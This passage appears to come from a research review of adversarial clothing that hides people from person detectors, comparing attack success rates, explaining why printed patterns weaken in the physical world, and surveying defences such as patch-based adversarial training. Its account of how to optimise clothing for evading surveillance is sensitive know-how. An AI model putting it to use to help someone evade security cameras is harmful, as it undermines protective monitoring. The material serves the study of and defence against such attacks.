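The shirts looked more effective when measured by average precision (AP) than by success rate. When a detector did find the wearer, it tended to draw several fragmented boxes, and the extra boxes lowered AP.

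This difference can be very large. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a later patch, T-SEA. On screen it cut a detector's AP from 85.0 to 21.2, but when a person carried a printed copy, it hid that person in only 1 of 120 photographs. The researchers attributed the gap to the same problem of multiple boxes. The cloak's 50% success rate is therefore a more useful measure than its AP.

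A cloak that hides its wearer in 50% of photographs also offers little protection against video. If each frame were independent, the wearer would escape detection in five frames in a row about 3% of the time. The real chance is probably higher, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. But in the group's demonstration video, the detector still picks up the wearer briefly from time to time, especially when they move, as a Reddit user pointed out to Goldstein.

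### Paper dolls

A sweatshirt takes time and money to make, so Wu and colleagues also made "paper dolls". They printed 20 COCO photographs, laid separately printed patches over the people in them, and photographed the result. The dolls let them experiment quickly, for example by crumpling a patch by hand to imitate folds that are hard to simulate.

Their main use was to investigate why the patches lost strength in the physical world. The researchers considered three possible causes:

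1. The camera and its software change the image through pixelation and compression.
2. Digital drawing leaves artefacts around the edges of a patch, and these help the attack on screen.
3. A large printed patch differs from the digital original in colour and texture.

The dolls keep the people, poses and backgrounds of COCO, and the small prints were very faithful. If large-format printing or unfamiliar scenes were the main problem, the patches should have worked far better on dolls than on posters. Against YOLOv2 they worked only slightly better, so Wu and colleagues attributed most of the loss of effectiveness to the camera's processing, pixelation and compression.

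The experiment makes the third cause less likely, but it can't separate the first two, the drawing artefacts and the camera. A paper patch laid on a photograph has real edges, so the test removes the drawing artefacts at the same time as it introduces the camera. Printing each digitally patched image whole and then photographing it would have kept the artefacts and isolated the camera's effect. The conclusion also depends on the judgement that the prints were faithful, and a colour shift too small for a person to care about might still weaken an adversarial pattern.

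### Was it the camera?

Wei and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how the camera affects the result. They photographed the same scene with six cameras, two conventional and four in smartphones. One person carried the patch from Thys and colleagues' method and another carried nothing. The detector's results for the person without the patch stayed fairly stable across cameras. The patch hid its carrier in 35% of the Canon photographs, none of the iPhone ones, and between 10% and 20% of those from each of the other four cameras. With 20 photographs per camera these rates are rough, but the range is too wide to be chance alone.

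The researchers then added a model of the camera to the optimisation. Every digital camera has an image signal processor, which turns the sensor's raw readings into a picture by correcting colour and tone and removing noise. The researchers trained a neural network with six adjustable settings to imitate this step. One part of the procedure improved the patch, while another searched for the camera settings that weakened it most. This is the min-max idea from adversarial training with the roles reversed, used to make the attack robust rather than the model.

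| How they made the patch | AP on screen | Success across six cameras |
|---|---|---|
| No camera model | 52.8 | 70.0% |
| Random camera settings | 45.5 | 68.3% |
| Worst-case camera settings | 37.7 | 95.8% |

The last row appears to support Wu and colleagues' explanation strongly, though part of that patch's advantage may come from better optimisation in general, since it was also the strongest on screen, where no camera was involved. The middle row complicates the explanation further, because random camera settings made the patch stronger on screen but no stronger in photographs.

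Compression, which Wu and colleagues had listed among the likely causes, seems to matter little. When Wei and colleagues applied JPEG compression to the photographs as a defence, the best patch still succeeded 93.3% of the time, and the success rates of the other two rose from about 70% to about 90%.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, compared digitally shrunken patches with photographs of printed ones and found that the two look less alike the further away the print is. Most attack software, including the cloak's, only scales the pattern down to fit the person. A camera also blurs fine detail with a filter in front of the sensor, averages the light that falls on each sensor element, and adjusts sharpness and contrast in software. Over long distances, the air also shifts colours towards that of the sky.

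Blurring removes fine texture first, so only a pattern's coarse shapes remain visible at a distance. Cheng and colleagues found that the coarse shapes that work far away differ from those that work close up, and a single pattern has to compromise between them. Blurring may also be one reason the larger pattern did better on Wu and colleagues' sweatshirts, since its details take up more pixels in a photograph.

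Lighting is a separate cause, and the camera's processing is only partly responsible for it. Schack and colleagues set up a table with a bottle, a cup, a tennis racket and a few other objects, and changed the conditions both physically and digitally. Tilting or resizing the patch had similar effects in both settings, though the digital patch was always stronger. Changes of light did not match:

- When they brightened the room until parts of the image were overexposed, the printed patch stopped working entirely. Brightening the image digitally had no such effect.
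- When they lit the scene with a coloured lamp, the detector's mean AP over all objects was 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they imitated the lamp digitally as closely as they could, it was 0.14, so the digital patch suppressed far more detections.

A small network trained to find the best digital imitation of the lamp's light could not reproduce it, even by combining changes in hue, brightness, contrast and saturation. The cloak's training used simpler changes in brightness and contrast, which covered even less of what real light does to a pattern.

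Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, attribute more of the loss in effectiveness to printing. They made patches for a car, a stop sign and three household objects. Digital patches lowered the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but stickers from an industrial printer that costs about $35,000 lowered it only to 0.90. More than 99% of the pixels differed between the digital patch and a photograph of the printed one.

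That last figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a pixel counts as different if it changes at all. When Biton and colleagues photographed an unchanged scene twice, 30 seconds apart, 78% of the pixels differed. They also used a camera to examine the print, so their comparison mixes the printer's errors with the camera's. To work around both, they projected the patch onto the object and optimised it on live camera images. This restored the attack under favourable conditions, but it removed the printer and brought the camera into the optimisation at the same time, so it can't show which of them had caused the problem.

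Some of the loss in effectiveness occurs even without printing or photographing the patch. *DePatch* (2024), a paper on patches against person detectors, reports that earlier patches perform significantly worse on screen when physical changes are simulated.

The camera is therefore a well-supported cause of the gap, and the variation between phones is hard to explain in any other way. The evidence that the camera is the main cause is weaker. It comes from 20 paper dolls, and later studies found that lighting and printed colour also matter. Those studies used other patches and mostly other detectors, so they don't show how much each factor weakened the cloak itself.

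### The claim and the headlines

On the project page, the University of Maryland advertised a pullover with patterns that "evade most common object detectors". The same sentence appears under the first picture in the paper. The text parodies a clothing catalogue and also mentions the microfleece lining, but Goldstein did sell the sweaters for a time.

The phrase can mean most of the detectors in common use, or the ones used most. Both readings are defensible for patches on screen, because every optimised patch lowered the AP of every detector well below its normal level. For a pullover, the paper's measurements contradict the first reading. The second is partly right, because the shirts beat one version of YOLO about half the time, and Goldstein later said YOLO was probably the most popular open-source detector.

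Early coverage claimed more than the page did. In December 2019, Synced wrote in *Personal Invisibility Cloak Stymies People Detectors* that the sweatshirts make the wearer undetectable to the detectors in "today's public surveillance systems". Wu and colleagues had tested research models on their own photographs, not any surveillance system. Synced gave no success rate but did mention that the attacks were less reliable than those on simple classifiers.

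*Machine Learning* (2020), an article in the University of Maryland's magazine, reports that the patterns "confuse the most common object detectors", but that only some of them worked when the team held printouts to their chests. Goldstein told the magazine that he didn't know why one pattern works and another fails, and that he mostly wanted to understand the limits of these systems. Speaking to Ars Technica for *How Not To Be Seen* (2020), he advised against relying on the cloak for a "Mission Impossible-style heist" at the Smithsonian.

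The sweater went viral in October 2022, three years after the paper, when a clip reached the front page of Reddit. Some of the new coverage was accurate. Hackaday's *Render Yourself Invisible to AI with This Adversarial Sweater of Doom* (2022) explained that the aim was to look for vulnerabilities in machine learning systems, not to make a practical cloak. Hackster's *This Real-Life "Invisibility Cloak" Hides You From Person-Detecting Machine Learning Models* had a confident headline but reported the 50% success rate.

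PetaPixel's *Real-Life 'Invisibility Cloak' Stops AI Cameras From Recognizing People* gave that figure only near the end. It also quoted the researchers as saying that "the YOLOv2 detector was able to fool the detector", probably because the project page had been translated into another language and back. The article wrongly said that the team found the pattern that helps a detector recognise a person and then printed the opposite. The team actually made the pattern by lowering the detector's scores step by step.

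Goldstein used the attention to play down the cloak. Writing as tomgoldsteincs, he called it an academic proof of concept that fails against different types of detector and in some environments, and warned that "nobody should rely on such a cloak to evade a person detection system". He expected it to fail entirely against a system unlike YOLOv2. His assessment is a little harsher than his group's results, since the YOLOv2 poster had also fooled FCOS. For the sweatshirts, though, it is much closer to the measurements than the line about the pullover.

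## Later adversarial clothing and newer detectors

The Maryland sweatshirts had four weaknesses. The pattern had to face the camera, folds in the cloth could distort it, people could easily notice it, and it rarely fooled any detector except the one it targeted. Later researchers made clear progress on the first three. In 2025, a printed shirt and trousers hid their wearers from one research detector in 96% of test images. Transfer to other detectors has improved less. In a simulated benchmark with 48 detectors, most patterns meant to hide people had little effect.

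### Folds and body shape

In *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), Xue, He and colleagues printed patches of 29 by 43 cm on clothes to hide people from YOLOv2. While optimising the patch, they simulated how a worn garment curves around the body, wrinkles, turns away from the camera and is partly covered by other objects. For comparison, they made a simpler patch that allowed only for changes in size, rotation, brightness and noise.

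At 3 metres and 15 degrees off centre, the simpler patch hid its wearers in 87% of photographs. Simulated wrinkles raised this to 94%, and all four effects raised it to 97.5%. But random crumpling had made the pattern worse in the Maryland tests, where Wu and colleagues bent the image itself. Xue and colleagues instead laid wrinkle textures over the image, which may have made the optimisation easier.

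The abstract gives success rates of 100% for photographs and 77% for video. The 100% is the best result at any single combination of distance and angle. On average, the full design hid its wearers in 93% of outdoor photographs at 3 metres and 69% at 4 metres. The 77% was measured with the simpler patch.

YOLOv2 also tended to detect a teddy bear where the person stood. Xue and colleagues pointed out that a teddy bear detected in a bank or at customs could itself attract attention. They made a patch that suppressed every label, but its success rate in digital tests was 72%, compared with 85% for the simpler patch.

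### Patterns that work from any side

An adversarial patch on the chest is of little use when the wearer turns round, and printing many copies of it on the clothing doesn't fully solve the problem. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the patch that Thys and colleagues had printed on a board. The whole patch, placed on people in photographs, lowered YOLOv2's average precision from 100 to 35. When the researchers repeated the patch like wallpaper and used pieces cut out at random, average precision fell only to 83. Most pieces contained fragments of several copies, and these were less effective in combination than one whole patch.

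Hu and colleagues therefore optimised a repeating texture so that any piece the camera captured should fool the detector. Random pieces lowered average precision to 36, almost as far as the whole patch had.

They had the cloth tailored into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Three people turned in a circle 2 metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 video frames per garment. Against YOLOv2, the texture succeeded almost every time from the front and back but less often from the side, where the camera sees less cloth. Success generally depended on the amount of cloth, with rates of 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt. The T-shirt's success rate also fell with distance, from 79% at 1.6 metres to 26% at 7 metres.

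Transfer between detectors remained poor and depended heavily on the one used to optimise the shirt. T-shirts made for YOLOv2 never fooled Faster R-CNN. T-shirts made for Faster R-CNN fooled YOLOv2 62% of the time, RetinaNet (another one-stage detector) 90%, and YOLOv3 only 24%. Someone who didn't know which detector was in use would do better with the Faster R-CNN shirt, but could not rely on it.

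### Clothes that look ordinary

A pattern that fools a detector can still be conspicuous to people. Some researchers looked for less conspicuous patches among the outputs of image generators, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022). *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023), the successor to the repeating texture, used camouflage instead. Its pattern, AdvCaT, consists of irregular patches of a few colours, which the optimiser may only move and reshape.

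The researchers asked 93 people to rate pictures of T-shirts from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). The AdvCaT camouflage scored 4.89, significantly higher than the five other adversarial patterns. Two ordinary designs scored 6.08 and 5.05, so the camouflage looked about as natural as the second of these. When worn, it would still stand out wherever camouflage clothing does.

To prepare the pattern for real cloth, the researchers optimised it on a 3D model of a dressed person, seen from all sides and with the clothes deformed in many ways. Three people then wore the printed clothes 3 metres from a camera, and Faster R-CNN missed them in 85.94% of frames. Clothes made the same way but without the simulated deformations evaded the detector in only 19.27% of frames, and random camouflage never did. This is better evidence for modelling cloth than the 10-point gain in *3D Invisible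 Cloak*, because here the pattern hardly worked without the modelling. *UV-Attack* (2025) extends the approach with a human model that can change pose.

### The strongest physical results

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, dropped the requirement that the clothes look natural and let the optimiser choose the colour of every point on a shirt and trousers. They filmed two people turning round in the resulting outfit, and Faster R-CNN missed them in 96.06% of the images. The researchers had optimised the outfit against several defended versions of the detector at once, rather than solely against the undefended one.

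Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) went back to camouflage in *AdvTiles*. They built the pattern from small tiles and let the optimiser change both the tiles and their arrangement. In physical tests, the clothes succeeded more than 90% of the time from most directions, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The main paper doesn't give the number of wearers or frames behind these figures, so the 2025 outfit is the better documented result.

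Adversarial clothing can also hide people from detectors that use thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), specially made clothing hid volunteers from YOLOv9 in 80% of indoor tests and 77% of outdoor ones. Clothing with a random thermal pattern succeeded in 27% and 23%, compared with 7% and 8% for ordinary clothes, so some of the effect comes from wearing any unusual thermal pattern. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothing that evaded several systems combining thermal and visible-light cameras in tests with five volunteers.

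### Older patterns on newer detectors

Wang and colleagues also tested earlier patterns against YOLOv5, a detector from 2020. They put each pattern on a 3D figure and placed the figure in street scenes in sun, in rain, at dusk and at night. Since many of the patterns were single patches, the researchers also tried repeating them over all the clothing. The table shows how often the detector missed the figure in these digital tests.

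| Pattern | Original form | Repeated over all clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' patch (2019) | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| NatPatch (2021), from an image generator | 37.7% | 66.7% |
| Hu and colleagues' texture (2022) | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| T-SEA (2023) | 41.2% | 94.6% |
| AdvReal (2026) | 72.5% | 97.2% |

Three further patterns cover the clothing by design. Random camouflage succeeded 12.8% of the time, AdvCaT 73.6% and AdvTiles 97.5%.

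As a single patch, the 2019 pattern was no better than random camouflage. The same method had hidden about 74% of the people from YOLOv2 in Thys and colleagues' digital test, roughly 60 percentage points more. The success rate fell partly because the tests differed, since Thys and colleagues used ordinary photographs of pedestrians, while Wang and colleagues viewed their figure from every side. Coverage also mattered. When repeated over all the clothing, as the second column shows, the 2019 pattern succeeded nearly five times as often as random camouflage.

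The 2022 texture did almost as well as AdvTiles when it covered all the clothing, as its designers intended. The 0.6-point difference is smaller than the variation between Wang and colleagues' own runs. The newest method produces a more natural appearance, but its attack was no stronger on this test.

The main paper doesn't state whether Wang and colleagues recomputed the older patterns for YOLOv5. If they did, the table shows only that the old methods still work, not that clothes printed with the original patterns do. The Maryland cloak was not among the patterns.

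Most of the evidence on newer models concerns AdvTiles. A pattern made for YOLOv8 (2023) succeeded 75.8% of the time against YOLOv5, 63.2% against YOLO26 (2026), and 97.2% against FCOS. It transferred much better than Hu and colleagues' YOLOv2 shirts, but it was tested in digital images, while the shirts were real. YOLOv8 and YOLO26 also come from the same developer and may share weaknesses.

Transformer detectors such as DETR predict a set of boxes without the usual priors. AdvCaT succeeded 89% of the time against Deformable DETR, a later version, when the researchers optimised the pattern for it. A pattern made for Faster R-CNN succeeded 65% of the time against Deformable DETR and 36% against the original DETR. Random camouflage succeeded about 5% of the time against each, so the change of architecture weakened the attack but did not stop it. None of these tests included vision-language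 models, which answer questions about images, and an attack on detection scores may not affect them.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

Three of the physical studies come from overlapping teams at Tsinghua University in Beijing and include tests on Faster R-CNN, so they ought to be easy to compare:

| Clothing | Wearers | Minimum confidence | Minimum overlap | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
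| Hu and colleagues, T-shirt | 3 | average over 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 93.0% |
| AdvCaT clothes | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, shirt and trousers | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 96.1% |

AdvCaT has the weakest result, but it was also tested most strictly. The overlap column gives the minimum IoU for a box to count as a detection. With a minimum of 0.5, a box around only the wearer's legs counts as a miss, as does a box that is far too large.

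The AdvCaT researchers measured how much this choice matters in digital tests:

| Pattern | Overlap 0.5 | Overlap 0.3 | Overlap 0.1 | Overlap 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' texture | 99.98% | 87.05% | 21.73% | 1.44% |
| AdvCaT | 99.52% | 99.40% | 99.21% | 95.18% |

Faster R-CNN had nearly always drawn a box somewhere on the person in the 2022 texture, but with the wrong size or position. The 99.98% is therefore close to meaningless for an alarm that responds to any person in view. The physical result of 93.0% for the same kind of texture used a minimum overlap of 0.5 and could be inflated in the same way. The 2025 study also returned to 0.5, and it is unknown how much of its 96% would remain under a stricter count.

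The tests also differ in the minimum confidence for counting a detection, as the 2019 board and T-shirt tests did. Hu and colleagues averaged their results over nine thresholds up to 0.9, and at the highest threshold a detector may also miss people in ordinary clothes.

Hu and colleagues halved the size of their video frames before giving them to YOLOv3, because that detector handles people of different sizes in separate branches and the people in the videos were too large for the branch that the pattern mainly attacked. The resizing is reasonable in a study of the texture, but a person walking past someone else's camera has no control over it, so the 70% success against YOLOv3 is weak evidence of how well the pattern would work there.

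The 2022 and 2023 studies also placed the camera about 1.4 and 1.55 metres above the ground, while surveillance cameras often look down from a wall or ceiling. In Wang and colleagues' digital tests, AdvCaT succeeded 47% of the time when viewed from 5 degrees above the horizontal. At 30 degrees it succeeded 15% of the time, slightly less often than random camouflage. AdvTiles' success rate fell only from 99% to 89% between the same two angles.

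Success rates are harder to interpret at long distances, because detectors also miss more people in non-adversarial clothes. At 9 metres, random camouflage hid its wearer 32% of the time, more often than AdvCaT did. Without such a control, a success rate also counts people the detector would have missed anyway.

Finally, video captures the bad poses that a moving person passes through, which a photographer can avoid in still photographs. Xue and colleagues' simpler patch succeeded in 87% of photographs at 3 metres and 15 degrees, and in about 77% of video frames.

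### A common benchmark

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, addressed these differences by testing in a driving simulator, where they could show every detector the same figure in the same place and change only the pattern on it. For each attack they rendered 7,200 images, covering ten kinds of weather, five distances, eight horizontal angles and two vertical angles. They ran 48 detectors on the images, including YOLOv8 and several relatives of DETR.

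Their success rate allows for the detector's ordinary mistakes:

success = 1 − (recall with the pattern / recall without it)

If a detector finds 90% of pedestrians without the pattern and 76.5% with it, the attack's success rate is 15%. With random camouflage as the control, the same formula lowers AdvTiles' success rate at 9 metres from 61% to 42%.

Most of the attacks on person detection scored below 20%. Hu and colleagues' repeating texture was the most effective. Some attacks scored below zero on some detectors, which means the pattern made people easier to detect. One of the attacks, InvisCloak, is apparently the Maryland pattern.

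Small patches do not explain the low scores, since Lian and colleagues covered the whole surface of each object after finding that patches on the front alone worked much less well. They attribute the gap between their scores and those in the original papers partly to newer detectors and partly to harsher conditions. When they took out rain, snow, fog, night scenes and long distances, several attacks on YOLOv7 became notably more effective. The YOLO models and DDQ, a transformer detector, resisted the attacks well, but some other accurate detectors did not, so accuracy alone does not explain resistance.

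These results seem to contradict Wang and colleagues' figures of over 90% for old patterns on YOLOv5. A more likely reason than bad weather is that Lian and colleagues used existing patterns, mostly designed for other detectors. A pattern usually works on the detector it targets and often fails on others, so the two results would be consistent if Wang and colleagues recomputed the patterns for YOLOv5. Weather cannot fully explain the difference, since both groups simulated rain and night.

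The benchmark therefore measures how well existing patterns transfer, not how well the 48 detectors resist clothing designed for one of them. A simulator also leaves out the printer and the real camera, both of which would probably weaken the attacks further.

### Practical threat or fragile demonstration

Most researchers who design these clothes present them as a practical threat. Zhang and colleagues argue that physical attacks raise "serious security concerns" because anyone can use them outside the laboratory and detectors are already widely used. Wang and colleagues call their work a step toward practical deployment. The physical results partly support this view, since a sweatshirt in 2019 worked about half the time from the front and back, and later outfits work most of the time from nearly every side.

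Lian and colleagues provide the main evidence for the opposite view. They also consider physical attacks dangerous in principle, but they found that weather, distance and angle easily change the outcome and that attacks on people have not kept up with new detectors. Goldstein similarly told people not to rely on his own group's cloak.

Much of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Xue and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the detector, partly because they consider it easy to find out which one a system uses, but they give no example of anyone doing so. An attacker might guess correctly, since many products build on a few open-source detectors, but a company can retrain or replace its model without telling anyone. The clothes would then have to fool a detector they weren't designed for, and results for this kind of transfer range from 0% to 97%.

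The evidence so far suggests that a well-prepared person who knows the detector, wears a full printed outfit and stays within a few metres of the camera could evade detection. There is little evidence that a garment can protect its wearer from cameras in general. Xue, Hu, Zhang and their colleagues all tested research detectors on their own footage, not on an installed surveillance system.

An attack that succeeds 96.06% of the time still leaves the wearer visible to the detector in about one video frame out of 25, or roughly once a second. A system that reacts to a single detection would catch the wearer, but one that waits for several in a row to avoid false alarms would be easier to evade.

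## Defending person detectors against adversarial patterns

To find people in adversarial clothing, a detector has to withstand large changes to one part of the picture. Free training and most alternatives to it protect against small changes to the whole picture, and some of this protection carries over to clothing, but unreliably. The most effective defence tested so far on adversarial clothing trains the detector on both kinds of change at once. Researchers have also proved guarantees for some detectors and classifiers, but these guarantees offer little protection against a printed outfit.

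### Robust classifiers against glasses and stickers

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) used printable patterns to attack classifiers that resist small pixel changes. Some classifiers used PGD training, and others used randomized smoothing (voting over noisy copies). The researchers added all the patterns digitally, so printing and photographing them did not weaken the attacks.

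The first pattern filled a pair of eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of a face image. An ordinary network that classified the faces of ten people was 98.94% accurate on clean images. The most robust PGD-trained version was less than 70% accurate on them, and strong eyeglass attacks reduced its accuracy to below 40%. Smoothed versions fell below 20%. Robust training did better against stickers on 40 stop signs, where the ordinary network classified 25% correctly, the best PGD-trained one 42.5% and the best smoothed one 62.5%.

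These results are probably weak because a patch lies outside the set of changes used in training. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8 out of 255 limits the whole change to a Euclidean length of 1.74, measured with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A 5-by-5 patch changes only 25 of the 1,024 pixels, but it can change each of their 75 colour values by up to the full 255, for a length of up to 8.7 on the same scale.

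Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik also tested whether the PGD training had failed. They ran PGD-20 with a budget of 8 on the face networks. One of the PGD-trained versions kept 73.6% accuracy while the ordinary network fell to 0%, so the training had worked against the attack it was designed for.

As a defense, they trained on images containing adversarial rectangles. They slid a grey rectangle over each training image to find where it raised the loss most, then ran PGD inside it with a very large budget. For a face image, the search tried about 2,000 positions, with a forward pass for each. A faster version used the input gradient to choose 30 candidate positions.

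The table shows accuracy on faces when a square patch covers part of the image:

| Face classifier | No patch | 5% covered | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| PGD-trained, budget raised to 16 | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.8% | 62.0% | 36.3% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| Trained on rectangles | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 81.2% | 24.2% |

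The training rectangle covered about 10% of the image, and the protection held for somewhat larger patches before it collapsed. PGD training made the face classifier more vulnerable to small patches. With 5% of the image covered, none of the eight PGD-trained face models exceeded 57.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for the ordinary network. On traffic signs, PGD training helped a little, raising accuracy from 58.6% to 70.2% when the patch covered 10% of the image.

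Training on rectangles did not protect the face classifiers against small changes either. Under PGD-20 with a budget of 8, their accuracy was 0%, the same as the ordinary network's.

### Adversarial training for detectors

A detector has a classification loss for its labels and a localisation loss for the positions of its boxes, and an attacker can raise either one. Zhang and Wang (2019) found in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* that the gradients of the two losses with respect to the input partly conflict, so an attack on the sum of the losses can be weaker than an attack on one of them.

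Their training method starts from a random point within the budget and takes one FGSM step to raise the classification loss. From the same point, it takes another step to raise the localisation loss, then keeps whichever image has the higher total loss and updates the weights on it. About six months later, *Fast is better than free* made single-step training from a random start popular for classifiers. Their method needs three backward passes per weight update, two for the attacks and one for the weights.

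Zhang and Wang tested the method on SSD, a one-stage detector, with a budget of 8. On the Pascal VOC photographs, AP over all classes under the classification attack rose from 1.5 to 29.1, but AP on clean images fell from 72.1 to 48.0. Attacking the sum of the losses during training gave an AP of only 18.3 under the same attack and 38.7 on clean images.

Chen, Kung and Chen refined adversarial training for object detectors in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021). Their attack spreads its effect more evenly over the objects in an image, and they cap each loss so that no single loss dominates.

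Li, Chen and Hu (2023) tested both refinements against a stronger attack in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, and both looked less useful. Earlier tests had let each PGD step use the full budget, while the new tests used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. Under the classification attack, SSD scored 19.6 with Zhang and Wang's method, 21.0 with the class-aware one and 20.7 with plain adversarial training on the summed losses.

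A third method failed completely. Dong, Wei and Lin had reported an AP of 41.5 for a detector with an extra network that tells adversarial images from clean ones. Li, Chen and Hu attacked the released model with the same budget, changing only the step size, and measured an AP of 0.7. An undefended detector scored 1.3. The extra network recognised large perturbations, but the attack got past it by taking several small steps.

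### What free training saved

Li, Chen and Hu found that the backbone, the part of a detector that extracts features, mattered more than the choice of loss. Developers usually train the backbone first as an ImageNet classifier. Li, Chen and Hu started from an adversarially trained backbone instead of the ordinary one used in earlier robust detectors. They then used free training on the whole detector, with a lower learning rate for the backbone.

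The table gives AP for Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC with a budget of 8. All the adversarially trained versions start from the robust backbone.

| Training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Free-2 | 75.7 | 25.7 | 45.9 |
| Free-4 | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |
| Free-6 | 64.7 | 31.1 | 49.7 |
| PGD-10 | 68.9 | 32.4 | 51.3 |

Free-4 matches ten-step PGD training with about a tenth of the compute. The paper lists PGD at "20×", but in units in which the free schedule is 2×. Counting passes gives a similar ratio, 11 to 1. Free training did worse in recent comparisons on classifiers, where it fell several points behind PGD.

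The robust backbone may be part of the reason, because the detector starts with much of its robustness. With an ordinary backbone, adversarial training reached only 58.5 on clean images and 19.0 under the classification attack, and training ten times as long did not close the gap.

The saving also excludes the time needed to train the backbone. Its developers typically used two or three PGD steps on ImageNet, which takes three or four times as long as ordinary training. Li, Chen and Hu could download a trained backbone. They suggested that free training might shorten the training of new ones, but did not test this.

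*FROD* (2023) describes another way to save computation with a robust backbone. The detector first trains on unaltered images, then switches to single-step adversarial training for the later epochs.

On COCO, which has 80 classes, robust detectors remain much less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. With a budget of 4, Li, Chen and Hu's free-trained Faster R-CNN scored 49.3 on clean images and 25.5 under the classification attack, while the ordinary version scored 62.2 and 0.1. A newer backbone and a smaller detection head raised the robust detector's scores to 56.5 and 33.3.

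### Training on patches and small changes together

Training on rectangles would be expensive for a detector, because a photograph may contain many people and each needs its own search for the worst position. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, replaced the search with free training and the gradients it already computes. For each minibatch, their method works as follows:

1. Choose a random square inside each object's box. Half of the objects get no patch, so the detector also learns from uncovered ones.
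2. Divide the square into 64 smaller squares and keep the half where the input gradient is largest.
3. Add the patch perturbation there, with a budget of 64, and a second perturbation over the whole image with a budget of 4.
4. Update the weights and both perturbations together, as in Free-8.

The researchers then tested the detectors on three patterns from earlier work: Thys and colleagues' patch, Hu and colleagues' repeating texture and the AdvCaT camouflage. They recomputed each pattern against each defended detector, as an attacker who knew the defence could. "Small changes only" is Li, Chen and Hu's free-training method. The numbers are average precision (AP) for detecting people in digital tests.

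| Detector and training | Patch | Texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, small changes only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS, ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS, small changes only | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, small changes only | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
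| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Training Faster R-CNN on images whose pixel values were changed by at most 4 substantially protected it against clothing that changes pixels by far more. The same training made FCOS easier to fool with a patch and gave DN-DETR, a transformer detector, no protection against either kind of clothing. Robustness to small changes can therefore carry over to adversarial clothing, but this needs to be tested for each detector.

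PBCAT did best in every column for every detector, and the small changes were important to its results on Faster R-CNN. When Li, Zhu and colleagues trained that detector on patches alone, AP was 35.4 against the patch, no better than without a defense, and below 2 against both kinds of clothing. Adding the small changes raised the three scores to 72.8, 24.9 and 19.5. Choosing the smaller squares by gradient then produced most of the gain against clothing.

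Simply enlarging the training patches did not work. In one comparison, doubling their side length lowered AP against the texture from 50.8 to 24.6. The researchers suspect that a large unrestricted patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from the image.

These tests again required an overlap of at least 0.5, so the undefended detectors' near-zero scores exaggerate the danger for a simple alarm. PBCAT's gains might also differ under a looser threshold.

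Accuracy at detecting people in clean images fell only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4 AP on the Inria photographs. But pedestrians in these pictures are easy to detect, so the loss may be larger on harder images or other classes.

Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight RTX 3090 GPUs, compared with 34 hours for free adversarial training on small changes alone. Li, Zhu and colleagues say PBCAT requires computation comparable to ordinary training, but they timed it only against the other adversarial method. Much of the extra time came from choosing patch positions on the CPU, which a better implementation could speed up.

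The physical evidence is more limited. The researchers tested a detector trained with PBCAT on four existing videos of people in adversarial clothes. It found the wearers in most frames, while the ordinary detector often missed them, but the researchers gave no detection rate. The clothes also predate the defence, so their designers could not have adapted the patterns to it.

PBCAT has not been applied to YOLO detectors, the family that the Maryland sweatshirts fooled. YOLO detectors use custom backbones. Li, Zhu and colleagues found no adversarially trained versions of these backbones, and considered training one on ImageNet beyond the scope of their study.

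### Finding the patch and removing it

Another approach leaves the detector as it is and cleans the image first. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested two early methods of this kind on ImageNet classifiers. Local gradient smoothing dampens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they often do in an adversarial patch. Digital watermarking blanks out areas with unusually large input gradients.

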